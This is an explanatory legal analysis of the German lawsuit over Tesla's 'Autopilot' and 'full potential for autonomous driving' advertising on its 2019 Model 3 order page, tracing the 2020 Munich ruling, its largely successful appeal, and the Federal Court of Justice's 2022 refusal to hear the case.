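# The 2020 Munich court ruling against Tesla's "Autopilot" advertising in Germany

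## What did Tesla advertise in Germany, and who could sue over it?

On 14 July 2020 the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) barred Tesla's German company from advertising its Model 3 with the word "Autopilot", the phrase "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" ("full potential for autonomous driving") and several related claims. Most of that ban no longer stands. The Munich Higher Regional Court declined in October 2021 to prohibit the name "Autopilot", and at the end of July 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected the plaintiff's attempt to appeal further, as Basic Thinking (2022) reported. Under the part that survives, Tesla must take more care when it refers to features that its cars do not have yet, according to electrive's *Autopilot doesn’t keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022).

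Autopilot is Tesla's name for a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must keep watching the road. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more expensive package of assistance functions, which Tesla sold in Germany in 2019 under the "Volles Potenzial" heading. The plaintiff, the Wettbewerbszentrale, is a private association of German businesses and trade bodies that sues over unfair competition.

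### The order page

The case turned on one screen of Tesla's German website, where a buyer in 2019 chose the equipment for a Model 3. Autopilot came with the car, and the "Volles Potenzial" package cost extra. The judgment, LG München I's *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), reproduces the text. Its main lines were these:

| German | English |
|---|---|
| Autopilot inklusive | Autopilot included |
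| automatisches Lenken, Beschleunigen und Bremsen | automatic steering, acceleration and braking (with regard to cars and pedestrians in the lane) |
| Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren | Full potential for autonomous driving |
| Navigieren mit Autopilot-Funktionalität: automatische Fahrt auf Autobahnen | Navigate with Autopilot functionality: automatic driving on motorways (from entry to exit, through interchanges and past slower vehicles) |
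| Einparkautomatik | Automatic parking (parallel and at right angles) |
| Herbeirufen: Ihr geparktes Auto findet Sie auf Parkplätzen | Summon: your parked car finds you in car parks (and comes to you) |
| Bis Ende des Jahres: Ampel-/Stoppschilder Erkennung mit Anhalte-/Anfahrautomatik | By the end of the year: recognition of traffic lights and stop signs, with automatic stopping and starting |
| Bis Ende des Jahres: Automatisches Fahren innerorts | By the end of the year: automatic driving in town |

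After the line about Summon, Tesla added "Unglaublich, aber wahr!" ("Unbelievable, but true!"). It presented everything listed before that exclamation as equipment the buyer could have now, and gave a date only for the two functions listed after it.

In a notice at the foot of the page, Tesla stated that the functions currently active require the driver's supervision, so autonomous operation is not possible. Before the "Autonomiefunktionen" (autonomy functions) could be activated, they would have to prove far more reliable than a human driver over billions of kilometres and receive legal approval. Meanwhile, Tesla said, the car would keep improving through updates over the mobile network. The German reads like a hasty translation. In the English notice, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla is being sued in Germany for allegedly false advertising on Autopilot* (2019), approval may take longer "in some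 jurisdictions", but the German has "je nach Rechtsprechung", which means "depending on the case law".

The two sides disagreed about how a buyer would find this notice. The Wettbewerbszentrale said that readers had to scroll to the very end of the page and that no asterisk directed them there. Tesla produced a screenshot to show that they did not have to scroll, and added that on any other screen the need to scroll would be obvious.

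Electrek, a news site on electric cars, saw no significant issue in this. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had explained what he meant by "feature-complete" when presenting the company's latest earnings, and Electrek understood that the town-driving function due by the end of the year would be another assistance system that the driver had to supervise. Tesla may well have intended that. But Musk gave the explanation to people following the company's results, and the three-word line on the order page did not include it.

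### What the car could do

The industry classifies such systems on a scale drawn up by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. The lawyers Ayad and Schuster (2020) describe the scale in *Der Autopilot*, a commentary on the judgment. At Levels 0 to 2, a driver is always present and supervises constantly. Of these, only Level 2 systems both steer the car and control its speed. At Level 3, the driver may turn to something else for a while but has to step in when the system fails. A Level 4 system needs no human help and can stop the car by itself, but it works only under set conditions, such as on a motorway or in dry weather. A Level 5 system drives without those limits and with no human driver at all. Ayad and Schuster note that the description of the standard advises against the words "autonomous", "self-driving" and "driverless", because people use them inconsistently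 and misleadingly.

Neither side disputed that Autopilot was a Level 2 system or that the two functions promised for the end of 2019 were still unavailable when the year ended. Ayad and Schuster would call Autopilot a "Level 3 light" at most.

Tesla told the court that its cars had eight cameras with an all-round view of up to 250 metres, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward radar, and that an on-board computer combined their signals into a picture of the surroundings more precise than human senses could give. Eight assistants used this equipment to keep and change lanes, avoid collisions, hold speed and distance, steer, park and navigate. Tesla argued that its cars were therefore already capable in principle of driving entirely by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's own notice that autonomous operation was "nicht möglich" (not possible). The two claims can be reconciled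 by distinguishing the hardware in the car from software that Tesla had yet to switch on, but buyers would have to think of that distinction themselves.

Summon was the most contested item. The Wettbewerbszentrale maintained that no driver could call the car over at the press of a button, and that several of the advertised functions were optional extras or still in beta, released for testing. Tesla replied that Summon existed, that it worked with nobody in the car, and that the Dutch vehicle authority had approved it for the whole European Union. A version existed in the United States by October 2019. Autovista24's *Tesla Autopilot promotion branded ‘misleading’ in Germany* (2020) describes an app that let owners call the car from up to 200 feet (about 60 metres) away, a beta release that drew criticism after several accidents and near misses. It is less clear what a Model 3 could do in a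 German car park, and the Regional Court left the question open.

Since 2017, the German Road Traffic Act has allowed highly and fully automated driving functions, which its drafters equated with Levels 3 and 4, but it requires a driver who stays alert enough to take over at once. Ayad and Schuster read this requirement as ruling out regular operation at Level 4, and in 2020 the Act did not cover Level 5. So even a car able to drive itself could not lawfully have done so in Germany without a driver ready to intervene, unless it was a test vehicle with a special permit.

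### Why a private association sued

German officials had objected to the name "Autopilot" well before the lawsuit. In October 2016 the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which reports to the transport minister, wrote to Tesla about it. A ministry spokeswoman confirmed the letter to Reuters and described it as a request to stop using "the misleading term Autopilot", according to the Reuters report in Fortune, *Germany Says Tesla Should Not Use ‘Autopilot’ in Advertising* (2016). The newspaper Bild am Sonntag quoted stronger wording from the letter itself, "we demand". The KBA also warned Tesla owners in writing that the system needed their constant attention.

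Germany was investigating Autopilot at the time, after two fatal crashes, one in China and one in Florida. Tesla answered that, as far as it knew, none of its German customers had misunderstood the name, according to DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016). ETSC's *Germany to Tesla* (2016) noted that the German website still used the name in early November. Three years later, the order page used it too.

Under unfair competition law, the KBA could do no more than write a letter. Germany has no public authority responsible for keeping competition fair, unlike in cartel law. Ottofülling (2025), a lawyer who has worked for the Wettbewerbszentrale for about three decades, explains in *Automotive Fallrechtspraxis unter wettbewerbsrechtlichen Aspekten* that companies police one another instead. Under the Act against Unfair Competition (UWG), a business can sue a competitor for an injunction or damages.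 Since 1909, associations have also been able to seek injunctions, because the public has an interest in undistorted competition too. The Wettbewerbszentrale is one such association, founded in 1912, and Tesla did not contest its right to sue.

English-language reports have mistakenly described the plaintiff as a state body. Electrive calls it a "regulatory agency" and Electrek a "consumer protection agency"; Claims Journal's *German Court Bans Tesla Ad Statements Related to Autonomous Driving* (2020) comes closer with "industry sponsored body". The association has no powers of compulsion or investigation. It sends a warning letter asking the recipient to sign an undertaking to stop, with a penalty for any breach. If the recipient refuses, the association can go to a conciliation board at a chamber of commerce or to a civil court, where it risks having to pay legal costs like any other plaintiff.

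CleanTechnica's *Is Tesla’s Autopilot Unwanted In Germany* (2020), whose writer discloses owning Tesla shares, alleged that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen all belong to the association that sued Tesla and pay it undisclosed fees. It also alleged that the association sues only when a member asks, and that one large German carmaker had reportedly asked for this suit. The article noted that Daimler, BMW and Audi used "automatic" and "autonomous" freely on their own web pages.

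The association does have close ties to the car industry. On 18 February 2020, while the Tesla case was pending, it held its fifth forum on automotive law. Ottofülling (2020), in *Rückblick*, lists representatives of German and foreign carmakers among the guests and an Audi lawyer among the speakers, and earlier forums took place at BMW's and Volkswagen's visitor centres. But Japanese carmakers also hosted forums, Mitsubishi this one and Toyota an earlier one, and the talks covered matters such as dealer contracts, design rights and customer data. Such events are ordinary for a trade association and do not show that anyone steered the lawsuit.

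CleanTechnica cites only unnamed "media sources" for the claim that a German carmaker prompted the case. Its statement that the Wettbewerbszentrale never acts unasked conflicts with the association's own brochure of February 2007, *Institution der Wirtschaft für fairen Wettbewerb*. According to the brochure, the association usually acts on complaints from business but may also act on its own initiative, nobody can commission it to sue, and it pursues members like anyone else. This is the association's description of itself and doesn't show that it treats members equally in practice. The brochure lists executives from Ferrero, McDonald's and the retailer Metro on the board and none from a carmaker, but it dates from twelve years before the suit.

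The association had 1,798 members at the end of 2025, all but 11 of them companies or other organisations, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Members paid about €2.8 million in fees that year, an average of under €1,600 each, though large companies may pay far more. The association reported no gifts and no public grants above €10,000.

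In 2017 the Wettbewerbszentrale sent 3,474 warning letters, which cost €2.23 million in staff and materials, or roughly €640 each. It claimed €299.60 from Tesla for the warning. Other income, including members' fees, has to cover the difference, so any carmaker that belongs to the association helps fund its work. But suing Tesla was a very small part of that work, and cars in general seem to be a small part too. The association's report for 2015 counts 112 warning letters and 22 court proceedings in what appears to be the whole motor trade. A rival such as BMW also didn't need the association to take Tesla to court, because it could have sued under the same Act in its own name.

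### The test in section 5, and the way to court

The association relied mainly on section 5 UWG, which forbids misleading commercial practices. The rule comes from EU Directive 2005/29/EC, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A practice is misleading if it contains false statements, or other information suited to deceiving people, about a product's main characteristics, including its risks, fitness for purpose and possible uses. The practice must also be "suited to causing" the buyer to take a decision "which he would not have taken otherwise", according to the law firm Spirit Legal's translation in *Palo Alto, we have a problem*.

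A court applying this first identifies the people the advertisement addresses, then reads it as the average consumer among them would. That consumer is reasonably informed and reads the text with the care appropriate to the purchase. The court compares the impression this reader would form of the product with the facts. Under the directive, even correct information can mislead through the way a trader presents it, so literal truth is not a complete defence. A clarifying notice, such as the one at the foot of Tesla's page, can in principle correct a false impression.

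LG München I noted that section 5 requires only a sufficient danger of deception, so a plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. Tesla's 2016 reply that it knew of no German customer who had misunderstood the name would therefore not have settled the matter, even if true.

The Wettbewerbszentrale sent Tesla a warning letter on 30 July 2019 and gave it until 8 August to sign an undertaking. After an extension, Tesla refused on 28 August. The association's statement of claim, dated 10 October 2019, asked the court to forbid the whole block of text and, separately, five parts of it: the word "Autopilot", the "Volles Potenzial" heading, the motorway line, the Summon line and the promise of automatic driving in town. For each breach, the association wanted a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for a managing director.

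When the association announced the suit, it focused on Tesla's promises for the end of 2019. It argued that some of the functions were not legal on German roads and would not become legal by then, so nobody could get the car that Tesla described. It added a second legal ground, a rule against giving the false impression that a product may lawfully be sold. Tesla answered that the rule covered only whether a product could lawfully be sold, and that its car could be.

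Tesla filed its defence on 10 February 2020, and the court heard the parties on 16 June. At the hearing, the association deleted the word "insbesondere" ("in particular") before its claim's reference to a screenshot of the order page. Tesla called this a partial withdrawal, but the court disagreed. Without the word, the claim covered "Autopilot" and the other phrases only as Tesla had used them on that page.

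## Why did the Regional Court find the advertising misleading in 2020?

The Regional Court (LG München I, case 33 O 14041/19) granted everything the association had asked for. It held that Tesla's order page would lead a buyer to believe that a Model 3 could drive without any human intervention and that German law allowed this (para 43). Both beliefs were false, because Autopilot was a Level 2 system and the Road Traffic Act had no rules for Level 5 (paras 36–38). The parties hardly disagreed about what Autopilot was, so most of the argument was about how a buyer would understand the page.

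### Whose reading counts

Tesla described its customers as people interested in innovation and high-tech products, who were generally well informed and would pay extra attention because of the price (para 17). It argued that such people would not take "Autopilot" to mean autonomous driving.

The court accepted the point about buyers' attention but not the one about their expertise. It reasoned that ordinary people looking for a car would also consider a Tesla, because politicians and the media were discussing the move to electric cars, the state was subsidising it, and Tesla presented itself as driving innovation in the field (para 40). They would read the order page more carefully than an advertisement for something cheap, and more carefully than a magazine advertisement for the same car, because they had to choose whether to add a package (para 41).

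The judges then decided for themselves how this average consumer would understand the page, reasoning that they were part of its audience as potential customers (para 42). According to Tesla, 98% of participants in a survey it had submitted did not associate "Autopilot" with a fully autonomous car. The court gave the survey no weight because only Tesla drivers had taken part.

The survey before the court was probably one that Tesla published in November 2016, although the judges did not date it. Korosec (2016) reported in *Tesla to Germany* that Tesla had commissioned that survey in response to the Federal Motor Transport Authority's objection to the name. For *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016), puls Marktforschung asked 675 German Tesla owners seven questions online. Three of the first five reminded them of warnings that Tesla gives in the car. The sixth asked whether, "based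 on these communications", they had understood that the driver must keep control, and 98% said yes. Only the seventh concerned the name, and 93% said that "Autopilot" had not caused them to believe that the car needed no supervision, while 7% said it had. If this was the survey before the court, Tesla cited the 98% as the answer to the wrong question.

The court had good reason to disregard the survey of owners in any case. Owners who have clicked through the warnings and driven the car know what it does, whatever they believed when they ordered it. And 7% of the 675 respondents, about 47 people, still said that the name had given them the wrong idea.

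The judges' reliance on their own understanding is harder to defend. A few lawyers are a very small sample, and the appeal court later read the same page differently. In the judges' favour, the average consumer is a legal standard that a court must apply with or without a good survey. Tesla could also have surveyed people who did not own a Tesla.

### "Autopilot" and the aeroplane

The court first considered the page as a whole, beginning with the name. It took "auto" as short for "automatic" and found that "Autopilot" therefore suggested travel under computer control with no manual steering. It also thought the name would inevitably make buyers think of aircraft, where, as the judges understood it, an autopilot takes complete control of the plane for certain parts of a flight and no human needs to intervene (para 44).

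Tesla argued that car buyers do not associate the word "Autopilot" with aviation and understand it as a general term for driver assistance (para 17). It submitted a Wikipedia extract, competitors' advertisements and a newspaper report. The judges replied that they had not encountered this usage in their own experience with cars and that Tesla's documents did not prove it. They also quoted the Wikipedia extract against Tesla because it described the pilot as free to concentrate on other tasks.

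Tesla had been making this comparison with aviation outside court for years. Tesla said in its October 2014 announcement, which Automotive Addicts reprinted, that the system was called Autopilot because it resembled systems that pilots use. In 2016, it told the German authorities that in aerospace the term had long meant a system "under the direct supervision of a human pilot", according to Electrek's *Tesla is being pressured by Germany and California DMV*. Owners had to accept a message comparing the system to "the autopilot function in airplanes" before they could switch it on. On the day of the judgment, Musk tweeted that Autopilot was "literally named after the term used in aviation", adding "what about Autobahn!?", as Ahuja (2020) reported in *German court calls Tesla Autopilot claims misleading*. The Autobahn remark points to a weakness in the court's derivation, whether or not Musk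 meant it to, because "Auto" is also the everyday German word for a car.

Musk has the stronger argument about how aeroplanes work. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells pilots in *Automated Flight Control* that they "must maintain vigilance over the system" and be ready to fly by hand. An autopilot set to hold a heading will hold it until the fuel runs out. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times.

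The court had to consider what car buyers believe, and most of them have never studied how an aircraft autopilot works. Matthew Avery, research director of the British car-safety company Thatcham Research, made this point in reply to Musk. He asked how many films have shown a captain switching on the autopilot and then leaning back, reaching for a coffee or leaving the cockpit. Jalopnik's *Tesla Has To Stop Misleading Germans With 'Autopilot'* added that pilots get far more training than drivers, so even buyers who understood the comparison would be less prepared than a pilot.

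The court's own account of aviation raises a further problem. A device that takes over for part of a journey, with the pilot on board, corresponds to a car whose driver may look away on the motorway. That would be Level 3 or 4, but the court inferred from it that "Autopilot" meant "completely autonomous". The association's lawyer similarly equated the two in a press statement quoted by Automotive Fleet, which referred to "autopiloted and autonomous driving at level 5". This need not change the outcome, because buyers who think they may look away from the road have already misunderstood a Level 2 system.

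The court found that the rest of the page reinforced the impression given by the name. Under a heading about autonomous driving, Tesla listed motorway driving, parking and Summon, and followed Summon with "Unbelievable, but true!". The court reasoned that buyers would at least conclude that the car already had the equipment to drive itself once the law allowed it, or that Tesla could easily add what was missing (para 45).

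### What each phrase suggested

Tesla objected that the court had to judge the page as a whole and could not pick out single phrases. The court acknowledged this general rule but made an exception for statements with a meaning of their own. It found that these phrases qualified because Tesla was advertising separate functions, some of which buyers had to purchase as a separate package (para 46). The association had also linked each phrase to the screenshot, so the judges could still read it in context.

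| Phrase | What a buyer would conclude, according to the court | What the court set against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" (para 47) | The car can drive fully autonomously | A Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise |
| "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" (para 48) | The car can drive itself, or could after a minor upgrade | A Level 2 system, and no German rules for Level 5 |
| Automatic driving on motorways (para 49) | The car can and may drive itself on any motorway while the driver does something else | The driver must watch the road throughout |
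| Summon (para 50) | A car may lawfully come to its owner with nobody inside | Not lawful in Germany |
| Automatic driving in town by the end of the year (para 51) | The function will arrive in 2019 with reasonable certainty | It did not arrive |

The heading "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" shows how the test works. The court considered how a careful buyer would understand it when deciding whether to pay extra for the package. That depends on the word "Potenzial". Tesla argued that this word made it clear that the cars could not yet drive fully autonomously, and that "autonomes Fahren" was only a loose expression for assisted driving. The court thought that buyers would expect a car that already drives itself or needs only small modifications to reach Level 5, and that they might well believe regulation was the only obstacle. It found the heading misleading because the cars had only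 a Level 2 system and Germany had no rules for Level 5. The court did not separately discuss whether the heading could influence a purchase, and hardly needed to, since this was the name of the package for sale.

Tesla's defence was inconsistent on this point. Tesla argued that "Potenzial" signalled a limit, but it also told the court that its cars could in principle already drive entirely by themselves (para 15), which is very close to what the court feared buyers would think.

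The court made no finding on how far the Model 3 was from Level 5, which left a gap in its reasoning. It listed what the car could do in 2019, whereas "potential" concerns what it could do later. But Tesla's notice made autonomy conditional on proof of reliability over billions of kilometres, which is more than a small modification. Ayad and Schuster write in *Der Autopilot* that nobody could foresee when, or whether, Level 5 would become technically possible, and that some experts thought it impossible. Musk was more optimistic, but even in July 2020, a year after the association's warning letter, he was still only predicting "the basic functionality for level five autonomy" by the end of the year, according to electrive's *German court deems Tesla Autopilot ads misleading* (2020).

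The court found the promise about driving in town easier to judge. A company can make a forecast in good faith and be wrong, but Tesla had written "by the end of the year" without adding "planned" or "expected", and it did not deliver the function by then.

### Summon and the Dutch approval

The court's reasoning on Summon is the weakest part of the judgment. The judges did not decide whether the function worked as advertised. They held that the line advertising it implied that driverless summoning was legal in Germany, and that this implication was false because a function that needs nobody in the car belongs to Level 5 (para 50). But Tesla offered Summon only for car parks, and a system confined to certain places is Level 4 at most.

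Tesla relied on the Dutch approval of Summon, which it said Germany had to recognise. The court dismissed this argument in a subordinate clause, saying that Summon was unlawful "unabhängig von der behördlichen Zulassung" ("regardless of the official approval"). This was too hasty, because according to *Der Autopilot*, the approval rules did not yet provide for vehicles at Level 4 or 5, and nobody had used the exemption for new technologies. If the Dutch approval was what Tesla said it was, the authority can hardly have regarded Summon as Level 5.

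The court might have reached the same result on other grounds. Besides technical approval, the Road Traffic Act requires a driver who is ready to take over immediately. An empty car has no such driver unless the owner standing nearby with a phone counts as one, which the judges did not discuss.

Technical approval also cannot settle whether an advertisement misleads. The Dutch authority approved Autopilot in 2015, but a year later it was concerned that the name, though not the system, could mislead, as a Reuters report in Fortune's *Why This European Agency That Vetted Tesla’s Autopilot Is Concerned* (2016) shows.

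### Why the notice did not help

Tesla relied on the notice at the foot of the page. The court did not decide whether buyers would see it, because it found the text too unclear to correct the false impression even for those who did (para 52). It took its standard from cases on eye-catching advertisements, in which a notice corrects a false impression only if it adequately explains exactly what is on offer (para 53). The notice must be clearer the more the product costs and the more dangerous a misunderstanding would be, so a car seller must meet a high standard (paras 54–55).

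By this standard, the court found fault with almost every sentence (para 57). Tesla began with "die gegenwärtig aktivierten Funktionen" ("the currently activated functions"), but the judges could not tell which functions these were. Tesla then described what would have to be proven about "Autonomiefunktionen" ("autonomy functions") before activation, which left it unclear whether some of them were already active. Readers also could not tell whether any legal approvals existed, and the clumsy reference to case law made it sound as though German courts granted them.

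This seems harsh, because Tesla ruled out autonomous operation in the first sentence of the notice, and the court had just assumed that buyers read carefully. Jalopnik, which welcomed the ruling, thought the American version, which says the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous", was clear enough.

The criticism is easier to understand from the viewpoint of someone considering the "Volles Potenzial" package. Tesla contrasted the functions that were already active with autonomy functions that were awaiting activation. A buyer could easily suppose that the package included the autonomy functions and that they were finished except for testing and permits. The heading encouraged this mistake, and the notice would reinforce it.

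Tesla also pointed to explanations elsewhere on its website, in the manual, on the car's touchscreen and at the handover. The court held that text elsewhere counts only if an asterisk or another clear sign leads the reader to it, and Tesla had not shown that the order page had one. Buyers get the explanations in the manual, on the touchscreen and at the handover only after the purchase, too late to correct the impression on which they bought the car (para 58).

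### Proportionality and delay

Tesla argued that a finding of deception would be disproportionate. The court answered in one paragraph that the goods were expensive and cars are dangerous, so the risk of misleading people was far from negligible (para 59). It said it had considered both sides' interests but did not specify any of Tesla's, such as the value of the "Autopilot" name, which the company had used since 2014.

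Lawyers and safety experts who supported the ruling also stressed the danger. *The Importance of Exactitude* (Allchorne and McCabe, 2020) recalled a British driver who switched on Autopilot on the M1 motorway in 2017 and climbed into the passenger seat. It is difficult to know how much the name contributes to such behaviour. Avery called "Autopilot" an especially misleading term but conceded that nobody knows whether drivers in Autopilot crashes were "taking a chance" or believed that the car could drive itself. This uncertainty did not matter to the court, which needed to find only a sufficient danger of deception.

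Tesla's last defence was that the association had waited too long. Tesla argued that the association must have known about the name, because it had been watching the company for years and had repeatedly taken action against it. Under German law, a claimant can forfeit a claim by staying inactive for a long time despite knowing of a breach, if the other side could rely on being left alone and built up something valuable as a result. The court saw no concrete evidence that the association had long known of the specific breaches in this case (para 61). The association had very likely heard of "Autopilot" by 2016, when German officials objected to it publicly, but the lawsuit concerned Tesla's use of the word on the 2019 order page.

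### What the court ordered

The order bans the whole block of advertising text and, separately, each of the five phrases in the table above. Tesla had complained that it could not see how these claims related to one another. The court explained that the "und/oder" ("and/or") between them meant that the ban covered each item alone as well as any combination (para 27).

The court barred Tesla from using any of the six to advertise a car's equipment as shown in exhibit K 3 ("wie aus Anlage K 3 ersichtlich"), the screenshot of the order page. The law firm Spirit Legal therefore overstated the ruling when it described it as a ban on using the term "Autopilot" for the Model 3's driver-assistance system. The judges did not prohibit the name in every context, and they did not say how much Tesla would have to change the page to keep using it. Spirit Legal also said that buyers could cite the misleading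 advertising to withdraw from the contract if an advertised feature had been an important reason for their purchase.

The court set the penalties the association had asked for, including fines of up to €250,000 per breach. Tesla also had to pay the association's claim for the warning letter, with interest, and the costs of the case.

The judgment was not yet final. The association could enforce the ban before the end of an appeal only if it put up €100,000 as security. Tesla appealed, and at the end of November 2020 electrive reported that Tesla was still advertising with the word "Autopilot".

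## Why did the appeal court lift most of the ban?

The Munich Higher Regional Court (Oberlandesgericht München) considered Tesla's customers better informed than the Regional Court had. In its view, people who visited the order page understood that the cars could not drive themselves in Germany and were not allowed to, so neither "Autopilot" nor "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" deceived them. The court did rule against Tesla over its promise of automatic driving in town by the end of 2019.

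### Advertising while the appeal ran

Tesla used the name "Autopilot" throughout the appeal. To enforce the ban during that time, the Wettbewerbszentrale would have had to put up the €100,000 security, twice the €50,000 at which LG München I had valued the whole dispute. The security protects the losing side if an appeal court later overturns the judgment. A claimant who has enforced the judgment must then pay for the resulting damage, even if the claimant did nothing wrong.

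That was a real risk for the Wettbewerbszentrale. Removing "Autopilot" from Tesla's German order page for a year might have cost Tesla far more than €100,000, and the association's liability was not limited to the amount of the security. No press report mentions that the association provided the security. If it did, and enforced the ban, it could have owed Tesla damages after the appeal court lifted most of it.

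Tesla did change the text around the name. The German car trade paper Automobilwoche reported during the appeal that Tesla was still using "Autopilot", though with qualifications. The website now described the system as one that "entlastet Sie beim Fahren" ("takes some of the strain of driving off you") and stated that autonomous operation was "nicht möglich" ("not possible"). Tesla had already made the second statement in the notice at the foot of the 2019 page. According to autoevolution's *Tesla allowed advertising of Autopilot and FSD in Germany*, Tesla made no concessions after the 2020 ruling. That is true of the names but less true of the wording around them.

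These changes may have mattered legally, because the Regional Court had banned the phrases only as they appeared on the 2019 screenshot. But rewording the page might not have been enough to avoid the order, because German courts also apply an injunction to later advertising that differs in detail but repeats the core of the offence.

In November 2020 the newspaper Welt am Sonntag reported that the Higher Regional Court would not hear the appeal until early October 2021, nearly fifteen months after the first judgment. Automobilwoche warned that the hearing might be delayed further.

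### What the Higher Regional Court decided

The appeal judgment's reasoning is known only from press reports, most of which draw on an article by Teslamag, a German news site about Tesla. According to Teslarati, an American site about Tesla, the judgment became public only in August 2022, ten months after the court gave it.

According to Basic Thinking, which gives the fullest account, the court refused to ban "Autopilot" because the people Tesla addressed on its website understood that its cars in Germany "weder autonom fahren können noch dürfen" ("neither can nor may drive autonomously"). The court accepted Tesla's argument that the context on the website made clear that "Autopilot" did not mean autonomous driving.

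Teslarati describes the reasoning slightly differently, saying that anyone who visits the website intending to buy a car is properly informed that it is not fully autonomous. If buyers already know that Teslas cannot drive themselves, Tesla could use the name almost anywhere it addresses them, including on a poster, but if they know it because the website tells them, Tesla could use the name only alongside a similar explanation. Tesla's own argument was about context, which favours the narrower reading, but the press accounts are too brief to settle the point.

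They also leave out how the appeal court dealt with the notice. The Regional Court had found almost every sentence of it unclear. The appeal judges may have thought it was clear enough or that buyers did not need it.

### Which wordings stayed prohibited

The Regional Court had banned six items, and the reports account for only some of them:

| Item in the 2020 order | After the appeal |
|---|---|
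| The whole block of text | Not reported |
| "Autopilot" | Allowed |
| "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" | Allowed |
| Automatic driving on motorways | Not reported; probably allowed |
| Summon | Not reported; probably allowed |
| Automatic driving in town by the end of the year | Still prohibited |

Reuters' *German court lets Tesla ads continue referring to autonomous driving* (2022) is the best evidence on the two names, because the news agency spoke to the Federal Court of Justice before reporting that Tesla could keep using both.

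The promise about town driving may not have been Tesla's only defeat. CleanTechnica's *German court overrules Tesla Autopilot marketing ban* (2022) describes it as the only point on which the judge sided with the critics. Basic Thinking, however, writes that Tesla had to delete phrases about, "unter anderem" ("among other things"), automatic driving in cities. The qualifier may only reflect a journalist's caution, or it may refer to the promise that the car would recognise traffic lights and stop signs, which Tesla had listed under the same deadline. The association had not attacked that promise separately, so the 2020 order covered it only as part of the whole block.

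The block is hard to classify because it contained the promise that stayed illegal. The court could have upheld the ban on the block for that reason alone, but this would have made little practical difference, since Tesla could have complied by deleting the last few lines.

The motorway and Summon lines are "probably allowed" because every report says that Tesla won most of the case, and a buyer who knows that the car can't drive itself would presumably read both lines with that in mind. This inference is weaker for Summon because the Regional Court had objected to the implication that a car may lawfully come to its owner with nobody inside, and a buyer wouldn't know from general knowledge about autonomous driving whether a car park is an exception.

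The reports also disagree about what was wrong with the promise on town driving. According to Basic Thinking, the problem was the description of the function, which Tesla had since renamed "City-Lenkassistent" ("city steering assistant"). According to Teslarati and CleanTechnica, it was the deadline, which Tesla had replaced with "in the near future". The association had challenged the deadline and the description together, as "Bis Ende des Jahres: […] Automatisches Fahren innerorts" ("By the end of the year: […] automatic driving in town"), so the ban covers the combination.

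The deadline was more likely the problem. Buyers who know that the car cannot yet drive itself in town still have to rely on Tesla to tell them what it will do by December. Tesla had also missed the deadline. It solved its legal problem by using a vague phrase such as "in the near future", which is much harder to prove false but tells buyers less.

Teslarati writes that Tesla had to change its website. According to Basic Thinking, the offending phrases were already gone by the time the outcome became known. Either way, the remaining ban had little effect on Tesla, although it still prevents the company from making the same kind of promise again.

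### The Federal Court of Justice

A party that loses before a higher regional court needs leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice on points of law. The Higher Regional Court refused leave, and the Wettbewerbszentrale filed a complaint against that refusal (Nichtzulassungsbeschwerde). The Federal Court of Justice rejected the complaint on 28 July 2022, a court spokesperson told Reuters. The rejection made the appeal judgment final.

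Reuters translated the term as "non-admissibility complaint", which sounds as if the association had complained that something was inadmissible. Basic Thinking made a bigger mistake by reporting that the Federal Court of Justice had decided that Tesla may continue to advertise its Autopilot, when the court had only declined to hear the case.

German law allows leave to appeal in two situations: when a case raises a question of fundamental importance, or when the highest court needs to rule in order to develop the law or keep lower courts consistent. A complaint against a refusal of leave must show that one of these applies, not just that the appeal court was wrong. The Federal Court of Justice may also reject such a complaint without giving reasons. Its July 2022 decision therefore does not show whether it considered the appeal judgment correct or mistaken in a way that mattered only to these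 two parties.

The complaint also faced an obstacle because both Munich courts applied the same legal test but disagreed about how buyers understood one web page from 2019. Such disagreements rarely raise a legal question that other courts need answered.

Germany's highest civil court has set no precedent on the name "Autopilot". The Higher Regional Court's judgment does not bind courts elsewhere in Germany, though they may find it persuasive. For example, a court in Hamburg or Berlin could still prohibit the name in a television advertisement, where there is no notice and the audience has not come to order a car.

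### Two readings of the same page

| | Regional Court, 2020 | Higher Regional Court, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the page | Ordinary people looking for a car, who read carefully | People who visit Tesla's website to buy a car |
| What they believe | The car can drive itself, and German law allows it | The car neither can nor may drive itself |
| "Autopilot" | Misleading | Not misleading |
| The surrounding text | Strengthens the false impression | Shows that the name does not mean autonomous driving |
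| Town driving by the end of the year | Misleading | Misleading |

Both courts had nearly the same reader in mind, someone who was about to spend a lot of money and would pay attention. The Regional Court thought this person would still believe the car was driverless, which is hard to accept of a careful reader in 2019, when nobody had seen a driverless car for sale.

The appeal court's reasoning, as reported, does not address a more plausible mistake. A buyer may know that a Model 3 cannot drive from Munich to Hamburg with nobody at the wheel and still believe that the driver can read messages on the motorway. The Regional Court had found this danger in Tesla's advertising line about motorways.

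Independent surveys measure the two mistakes separately. In June 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers in the United States. The institute gave them the names of five Level 2 systems, without the carmakers' names, and asked what would be safe to do while each system was on. For "Autopilot", 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Driving Assistant Plus". More people also thought it safe to read or send texts with "Autopilot" than with the others. Only 6% thought they could nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other systems.

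These figures partly support each court. If most people took "Autopilot" to mean a car that needs no human at all, far more than 6% should have been willing to sleep in it, so that result favors the Higher Regional Court. But the name also made people noticeably more willing to stop steering, even though Tesla's system requires hands on the wheel, and that favors the lower court. An advertisement is misleading under section 5 UWG if a substantial part of its audience misunderstands it, even if that part is not a majority. A gap of at least 15 percentage points between "Autopilot" and its rivals could well meet that standard.

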